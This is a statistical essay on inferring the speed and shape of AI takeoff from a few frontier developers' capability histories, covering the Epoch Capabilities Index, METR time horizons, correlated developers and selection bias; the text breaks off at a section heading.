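# Inferring the speed and shape of AI takeoff from a few frontier development histories

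## What is AI takeoff, and what counts as a development trajectory?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed of a takeoff refers to how long that period lasts, and its shape refers to how the rate of progress changes during it. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so forecasters rely on records of the run-up from the few companies that build the most capable AI models, along with some disputed comparisons with older technologies. How well this evidence supports a forecast depends on what the forecaster measures and what counts as a separate case.

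### Speed

Forecasts of takeoff speed differ partly because forecasters choose different start and end points. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It also lists the three speeds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

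Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts measuring much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), and stops at 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about even odds that this takes less than three years, a one-in-four chance of less than one year, and an 80% chance of less than ten. When Davidson counted only tasks within AI research, the chance of less than three years dropped to about 30%. Both figures come from the same forecast, but the second is lower because the period it covers starts sooner, before AI is much help to its own developers. Davidson's best guess for the last stretch, from human-level AI to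 superintelligence, which is takeoff in the strict sense, was under a year.

The full report, which Open Philanthropy published, calls the 20% mark "fairly arbitrary." A few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, could push AI past a lower mark like 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

### Shape

Suppose an AI model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and its successors can complete longer ones. The invented numbers below show four ways that task length could grow over the next three years.

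| Shape | Task length at the start and after 1, 2 and 3 years (hours) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The same amount added each year |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8 | The same multiple each year |
| Faster than exponential | 1, 2, 6, 24 | The multiple itself rises |
| Sudden jump | 1, 2, 40, 80 | One break, then the old multiple again |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat steady exponential growth as a knife-edge between growth that fizzles out and growth that keeps speeding up. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, collected the reasons people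 had given for expecting a sudden jump near human-level AI, while noting that a small group could conceivably take over the world without one.

A smooth takeoff can still be fast. Davidson gave about a 15% probability to a takeoff of less than a year even if progress has no kinks, because the slope might be very steep. But shape does affect speed. In Davidson's simulation, going from 20% to 100% takes roughly 12 years if AI contributes nothing to AI research, and about five if AI does contribute and progress speeds up along the way.

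### Capability and economic impact

AI's effects on the world follow a separate trajectory from its capabilities, and probably a later one. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but weakly expected its deployment to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks in about ten. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms resist replacement, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines.

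The gap is already visible on a small scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability ranking, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The best-known test of takeoff speed, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, uses economic output. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles within four years, and that doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. The test needs this order to separate slow from fast, because any growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

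Either would be extraordinary, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists past doubling times for economic output: 40 years for the doubling that ended in 1940, 15 for the one that ended in 1975, and more than 20 for the current one, which means growth of at most 3.5% a year. Christiano expected the slow version because he thought very powerful AI, enough for growth of perhaps 50% a year, would arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, disagrees, and much of their dispute is about how to interpret history.

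*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a good objection to Christiano's test. AI could improve gradually and still fail it, because the AI-driven part of the economy may stay too small to notice until just before it takes over. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units and grows 3% a year, while AI produces 0.1 units and grows fivefold every year. After four years total output is about 175, short of a doubling. A year later it is about 428. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

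By the same test, takeoff has not begun, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Some conclude that the debate over slow and fast takeoff remains open, since it was always about AI much more advanced than anything that exists. Others reply that takeoff is already under way in a form nobody modelled, with systems that are better than most people at some things, worse at others, and already speeding up programming and mathematics. The second group has a point about capability, but even on its view most of the existing record comes from before human-level AI, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens afterwards. Forecasters who rely on that record must also assume that whatever drives progress now will keep driving it in a similar way once AI is past human level, and no amount of data from before that point can establish this.

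### Development trajectories

A development trajectory is a record over time of one developer's inputs (compute, staff and money) and the capabilities of the models it released. Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run models. The main histories come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with shorter or patchier ones from xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

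Outsiders see little of the input half. The fullest look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training methods, compute and the scores of unreleased models, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

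The output half of the record is also incomplete, and the gaps can change the trajectory's apparent shape. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could describe a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks that description no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

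### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Drawing a trajectory requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) can't provide this, because early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and within a year or two new models all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability.

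The statistics come from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The chance that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b and discrimination a is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. In ECI, each "item" is a whole benchmark, so P is the model's expected score on it.

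Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, a(θ − b) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, so its expected score is σ(0.97), or 72%. On WeirdML the same model should get 59%. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI separates the two models far better, but it does so over a narrower range of ability, since the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points, against about 35 on WeirdML. In practice, Epoch starts with the scores and looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best account for all of them.

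The units are arbitrary, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score the same. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise of 15 points a year is therefore informative only when compared with another rate on the same scale. The acceleration factor is the recent rate of capability growth divided by the earlier rate. If growth rose from 10 points a year to 15, the factor is 1.5.

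A single number like the ECI cannot capture every difference in what models can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark but lower than predicted on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Two developers with the same ECI may therefore have been building rather different systems.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also scores unreleased models. According to online notes headed *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores because too few results link the internal and public data.

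### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is easy to understand because it is measured in human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

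For GPT-5 that point was 2 hours 17 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 could work alone, and GPT-5 usually finished much faster. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success was not 50% on every two-hour task.

The measure is less reliable for long tasks because good ones are scarce. METR (2026) had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

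In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But the models' judgment lagged, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

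ECI and the time horizon roughly agree about which models are better, but the same developer's progress can be linear on one and exponential on the other. When the index launched, a gain of five ECI points went with about one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At that rate, a developer that gains 15 points every year improves linearly in ECI, while its time horizon doubles about three times a year, which is exponential growth. A claim about the shape of progress therefore needs to include the measure used. A claim of acceleration depends less on the measure, provided that the conversion between the two holds steady, because if ECI growth speeds up, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially.

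### Models, developers and one technology

The sample includes many models but few developers. ECI and Anthropic's related index use scores from hundreds of models. METR's log of additions to its time-horizon page from March 2025 to May 2026 covers seven developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for most of the points. Of the 20 models the log names individually, OpenAI made eight, Anthropic six, DeepSeek and Google two each, and xAI and Moonshot one each. The log also includes an unspecified number of Alibaba's Qwen models.

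Successive models from one developer are also closely related. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with much the same people and methods behind it. Opus 4.6's score helps to estimate Anthropic's trajectory more precisely, but it provides almost no evidence about whether another developer's trajectory would look similar.

Suppose someone wants to estimate the typical yearly gain in ECI among leading developers and knows the exact rates for three of them. If true rates vary across developers with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of the three has a standard error of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points, as an estimate for developers in general. Data on a hundred more models from the same three companies would not reduce this error, because those companies' rates are already known. Adding nine more developers would halve it. Even this calculation is optimistic,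 because it treats the companies as independent when they share chips, ideas and staff.

All the companies in METR's log build large language models, so even twelve developers would be examples of only one technology. These models are neural networks that learn first from enormous amounts of text and then, increasingly, from practice on problems with checkable answers. If that approach hits a limit, it may well do so everywhere at about the same time, and if it speeds up at one developer, the others may soon follow. Data from hundreds of models can show how fast language models have been improving, but only a handful of developers can provide evidence on whether a speed-up at Anthropic would recur elsewhere. There are no completed cases of a technology passing from human ability to far beyond it.

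## How many independent trajectories are there?

Seven companies, from OpenAI to Moonshot, account for most of the record. They share chips, ideas and staff, so if all seven sped up at a similar level of capability, a single cause could explain it. Their trajectories would then be much weaker evidence than seven independent ones.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have known about this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, a survey of marriage customs among about 350 peoples. Tylor counted how often pairs of customs occurred together. For example, some peoples named a father after his child ("father of Mary"), and some banned contact between a husband and his wife's relatives. Fourteen peoples did both, compared with about four expected by chance. Tylor took such overlaps as evidence of causes that operate across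 all of humanity.

The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that peoples might share customs because they had borrowed them from neighbours or inherited them from a common ancestor. If all 14 peoples descended from two that had both customs, Tylor would have had two cases of the customs going together instead of 14.

The objection still overturns results. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) re-examined the theory that countries with more infectious disease develop more authoritarian cultures. The link was weak or absent after accounting for which countries were related and which were close together. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but nearby nations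 resembled one another. An ordinary regression should find a false relationship in about 5% of such datasets, but when the resemblance was strong, it found one in up to 77%. The paper also reanalysed 12 published correlations across nations and found that half were compatible with no relationship.

### What ties AI developers together

AI developers share origins too. All the leading companies build on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and xAI's founding team included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed.

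Developers also borrow from each other. They can use published methods if they have enough compute, and they can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. DeepSeek openly used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

Even developers that never copied each other would share suppliers. Most train on Nvidia chips and Google designs its own, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures both. A chip shortage or a better generation of chips therefore affects nearly all developers at about the same time.

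Developers also aim at the same benchmarks, which can make them look more alike than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the tests they can see. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a mistake about one benchmark's difficulty can also shift several developers' scores together.

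Reasoning models were a shock common to all the developers. OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models by the end of February. Any jump these models caused in the five capability curves is therefore one event that spread quickly, rather than five independent ones.

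### Effective sample size

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases in hand. Suppose there are n developers, that their growth rates each have variance σ², and that every pair of rates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

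With independent developers the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five developers with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent trajectories. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3.

| Developers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
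| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If developers' trajectories have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent trajectories cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many developers there are. For a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.25. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three frontier champions in the United States and a rotating cast of dozens in China. The extra companies matter a great deal for competition, but if they are closely tied to the leaders, they add almost nothing to a forecaster's evidence about the pace of the technology.

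The same formula applies to many models from one developer. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives an example from heart research, with 20 cells from each of ten animals and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal. The 200 cells provide only as much information as about 19 independent cells. Heart researchers can solve this problem by using more animals, because one animal's heart does not influence another's, but AI forecasters can't solve it by adding developers, because developers influence each other.

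Correlation between developers also increases the error in an estimate of typical growth. If growth rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points a year, the average of five independent developers has a standard error of 1.3 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 2.7 points, only slightly less than the 3 points for a single developer.

The true value of ρ is unknown. It can't be estimated from raw scores, because any two developers' scores rise over time and so correlate almost perfectly. The relevant correlation is between departures from expected growth, meaning how often one developer does better than its past suggests when another does too. A few years of irregular releases allow only a rough estimate. For the overall pace of progress, the ties between developers make a value near 0.8 more plausible than one near 0.3, though this is a judgement.

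The formula also assumes every pair of developers is equally close, which is clearly wrong for, say, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. Bromham and colleagues account for unequal ties between cultures with a table of how closely each pair is related. They argue that even crude information about these ties is better than none, because leaving it out amounts to assuming the cases have no shared history. A forecaster could build a similar table for AI developers from their chips, staff and teacher models.

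### Comparing one developer with another

Correlation weakens conclusions about the technology as a whole, but it can sharpen comparisons between developers. The difference between two developers' growth rates has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ),

which shrinks as the correlation rises. Whatever affects both equally, such as a new generation of chips, cancels out. With the same standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two unrelated developers typically varies by 4.2 points, and with a correlation of 0.8 by only 1.9. Suppose one developer gives its researchers a much better AI assistant and then outgrows a rival by 5 points. Between unrelated developers a gap that size is unremarkable, but between closely correlated ones it is a fairly strong hint that something changed at the first.

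If the rival copies the results within a few months, both developers speed up and the difference between them disappears, even though the assistant caused the speed-up. A comparison between developers also can't detect the effect of anything that all developers adopt at the same time.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how far differences between models come from compute and how far from techniques that one company keeps to itself. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For performance they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark, adjusted for guessing. They then fitted the regression

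ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is a model's score and c is its training compute. The term δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the effect of the developer, and ε is the remainder, which they attribute to the individual model. They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent change in compute, in orders of magnitude. Models from the last of the three periods had a δ of 0.69 relative to those from the first, so shared progress had made training about 7.5 times as efficient (10^(0.69/0.79)).

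Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in performance by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. They did this for all 809 models, for 122 from major developers, and for the larger and smaller halves of those 122.

| Source of difference | Share of variation in performance |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% across all models, 45% among major developers |
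| Shared progress | 3–10% |
| Company effects | 14–34% |
| Individual model | 32–47% |

Compute mattered more at the frontier, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The compute figures for large closed models are estimates by outsiders, but the main results held when Mertens and colleagues left those models out.

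The small share for shared progress is weak evidence that developers are mostly independent. A method that improves everyone's models equally creates no differences between models released at the same time, so it adds little to these shares however important it is. Compute is also partly a common cause, because developers expanded it during the same investment boom and with the same generations of chips.

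The company effects don't establish independence either. Each is a fixed advantage over the whole period. If one developer always scores higher than another but both improve by the same amount at the same time, the regression finds a company effect even though their growth is perfectly correlated. Mertens and colleagues also include teacher models in a company's "secret sauce", so some of it may come from other developers' models. The estimates are also very imprecise for the companies that matter most to takeoff. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and the estimates for Anthropic and xAI are no clearer.

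Evidence of independent growth is more likely to be in the share for individual models, which includes breakthroughs that helped one company for a while, though it also includes specialisation and luck. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The study shows that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute, but it does not estimate whether their growth rates rise and fall together. It also leaves out reasoning models, so it covers little of the period in which AI might have begun to speed up AI research.

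### Are Chinese developers a replication?

Chinese developers are the closest to a second, separate attempt at the same technology. They have different investors and, because of US export controls, less access to the best chips. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms use fewer resources.

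The gap between them is short. Most measurements compare open-weight with closed models, which is a reasonable proxy because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model that matched it became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These figures slightly understate the typical gap, because they are measured at release and the lag then grows every day until the next release. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and its lag had reached 93 days.

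Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizon. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. All these comparisons use released models, and American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

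We would expect a short lag whether Chinese developers had found their own way to the same capabilities or were following closely behind. If they were following, an American speed-up would reappear in China a few months later, but that would not be independent evidence of it. Chinese developers' uneven results fit this second explanation somewhat better, though they don't settle it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers, among other things, how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A model can evidently come close to the leaders on general benchmarks and remain far behind on a harder skill.

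Faster growth among followers is ambiguous too. Mozilla found that the time horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But followers can improve quickly by reusing solutions the leaders had to discover, and that pace may not continue once they catch up.

Cutting off access to American models' outputs would be a useful test of whether Chinese progress depends on distillation. If progress slowed while the chip supply stayed the same, distillation must have mattered. In practice, access and chip supply are changing together. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and points to export controls, still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. A wider gap would therefore have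 at least two possible causes.

Chinese developers provide some separate evidence because their hardware is different. They have shown that a company can stay within months of the frontier with worse access to chips, which counts against the idea that doing so requires the largest stock of hardware. They provide much less evidence about whether a developer at the frontier, with nobody to follow, will speed up.

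### Developers that fell behind

Studying only the companies now in the lead creates a different problem, because companies that fell behind may share the same traits. Scholars of economic development, for example, had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control over labour, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries, which the earlier scholars had not examined, repressed labour just as often.

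A study of today's AI leaders could make the same mistake. Suppose they all have enormous compute and use AI heavily in their own research. Without data on developers that had both and still fell behind, researchers can't tell whether either factor produced the leaders' fast progress.

Some developers have fallen behind or left the race. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists key open-weight releases since 2023. All four from that year came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Of the 11 after July 2024, ten came from Chinese developers and one from OpenAI. Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips throughout, so plentiful compute evidently did not guarantee it a place on the list. Inflection AI left more abruptly. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said approached GPT-4's performance, and later that month Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its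 staff. Its record ends there, so a plot of only companies with a long series of models will leave it out.

Even if takeoff depends on the fastest developer, the others matter for some questions. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, observes that disputes of this kind are often about the appropriate frame of comparison. The leaders' records are enough to show how fast the frontier has moved. But to explain why the leader is fast, or to estimate how long a lead or a burst of progress usually lasts, we also need the records of the companies that fell behind.

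The frontier can look steadier than any one developer's progress, because its record switches to whichever developer is ahead. Suppose one developer scores 100, 104 and 120 in three successive years, and another scores 98, 112 and 113. The best score each year is 100, 112 and 120, which looks fairly steady, although each developer made a large gain in one year and a small one in the other. A forecaster who assumed that a single company progresses as smoothly as the frontier would underestimate how erratic its progress is.

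Geddes also warned against choosing a case because of how it looks at the end. In a study that ended in 1961, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chileans were learning to control inflation. Inflation was 33% in both 1958 and 1959, then 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, those two low years looked like an exception. Anthropic's trajectory attracts attention partly because its latest models have improved unusually fast, so the same caution applies to any estimate of acceleration that depends on the last few points.

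## Do the capability curves show acceleration?

Frontier AI models have improved faster since about 2024 than they did before, on most measures that cover both periods. It is much less clear whether progress has kept accelerating since then. This matters more for takeoff, because continued acceleration would lead to very different capabilities than a single speedup followed by steady growth.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

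Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful public attempt to answer both questions. It uses four metrics: ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index for WeirdML V2. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling becomes a straight line, and then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

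| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can change once, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, with at most one break | Can change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
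| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Curves with more adjustable numbers nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged all eight curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared the predictions with the later scores, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process.

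Suppose a developer's scores at six-month intervals are 100, 105, 110, 115, 125 and 135. A straight line fitted to the first four predicts 120 for the fifth, 5 points too low. Refitted to include the fifth score, the line is steeper and predicts 129 for the sixth, 6 points too low. If a curve that bends upwards predicts both scores more accurately, that is evidence of acceleration.

Epoch's first training sets ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. This gave each curve at least four or five points to start from. Epoch decided beforehand to focus on errors over the six months after each training set. It also checked whether a different curve ranked first when it left out single observations or a tenth of the data at a time.

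The reasoning split did best across ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, and the single line did not do best on any of the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single line did best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change.

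The result is good evidence that something changed, but it rests on less data than a comparison of eight curves might suggest. The power law and the reasoning split each have four adjustable numbers, so fitting them to four or five points leaves almost no data to check the fit. The earliest training sets for ECI and the time horizon ended before OpenAI previewed o1 and contained no reasoning models, so the split could be tested only in the later rounds. Those rounds also overlap. Once reasoning models had raised scores, a single line fitted mostly to older models would predict too little in round after round, each time for the same reason.

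Epoch itself says the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computing power on each answer, trained them to write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three metrics that sped up rely heavily on those subjects, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

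For each of the three metrics, several other upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. This is a serious gap for forecasting takeoff because the curves have different implications. If the split is right, progress moved to a faster but steady pace, with no sign in the curve of self-sustaining acceleration, whereas a hyperbola would mean that progress will keep speeding up until the curve no longer holds.

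### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR's original estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95% confidence intervals where METR calculated them:

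| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth, while a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth. Starting from the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, the slower rate leads to tasks of about three working weeks and the faster one to tasks of four or five months. Even within the interval of 107 to 161 days, two-year growth ranges from 23-fold to 113-fold.

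Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth between the two columns, even though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

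The trend is still more robust than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times are less affected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

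Errors that affect weak and strong models differently are more serious. METR (2026) reports that a setting in its own curve-fitting had tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise them for strong ones, which would make growth look faster than it was. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, after it had published the figures in the table. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, and the available data can't rule this out. In that case the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

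The uncertainty for a single new model is often too large to show whether the trend has changed. In January 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20. The larger task set narrowed that interval to between about 3 and 12 hours, but intervals soon widened again for stronger models. According to Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks were long enough to test the model. The top of its interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

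Many people suspected that Mythos marked a second acceleration. Anthropic announced it about two months after Opus 4.6. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours to about 17 in that period. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's internal index to predict about 40 hours, which would have meant much faster growth. Both numbers are well inside METR's interval, so the measurement could not distinguish between them.

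Todd was still cautious about the acceleration. Mythos was one data point, and Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow spell or have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. Todd found these two explanations more plausible than two others that would make the speed-up last: models might be learning general skills that carry over from long tasks to longer ones, or AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

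Whether a model appears to be above trend can also depend on the success rate used. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend at a 50% success rate, but on it or just below it at 80%. We would expect a jump in capability to appear at both levels, so some of the excess at 50% may well have been noise.

### Searching for the date of a break

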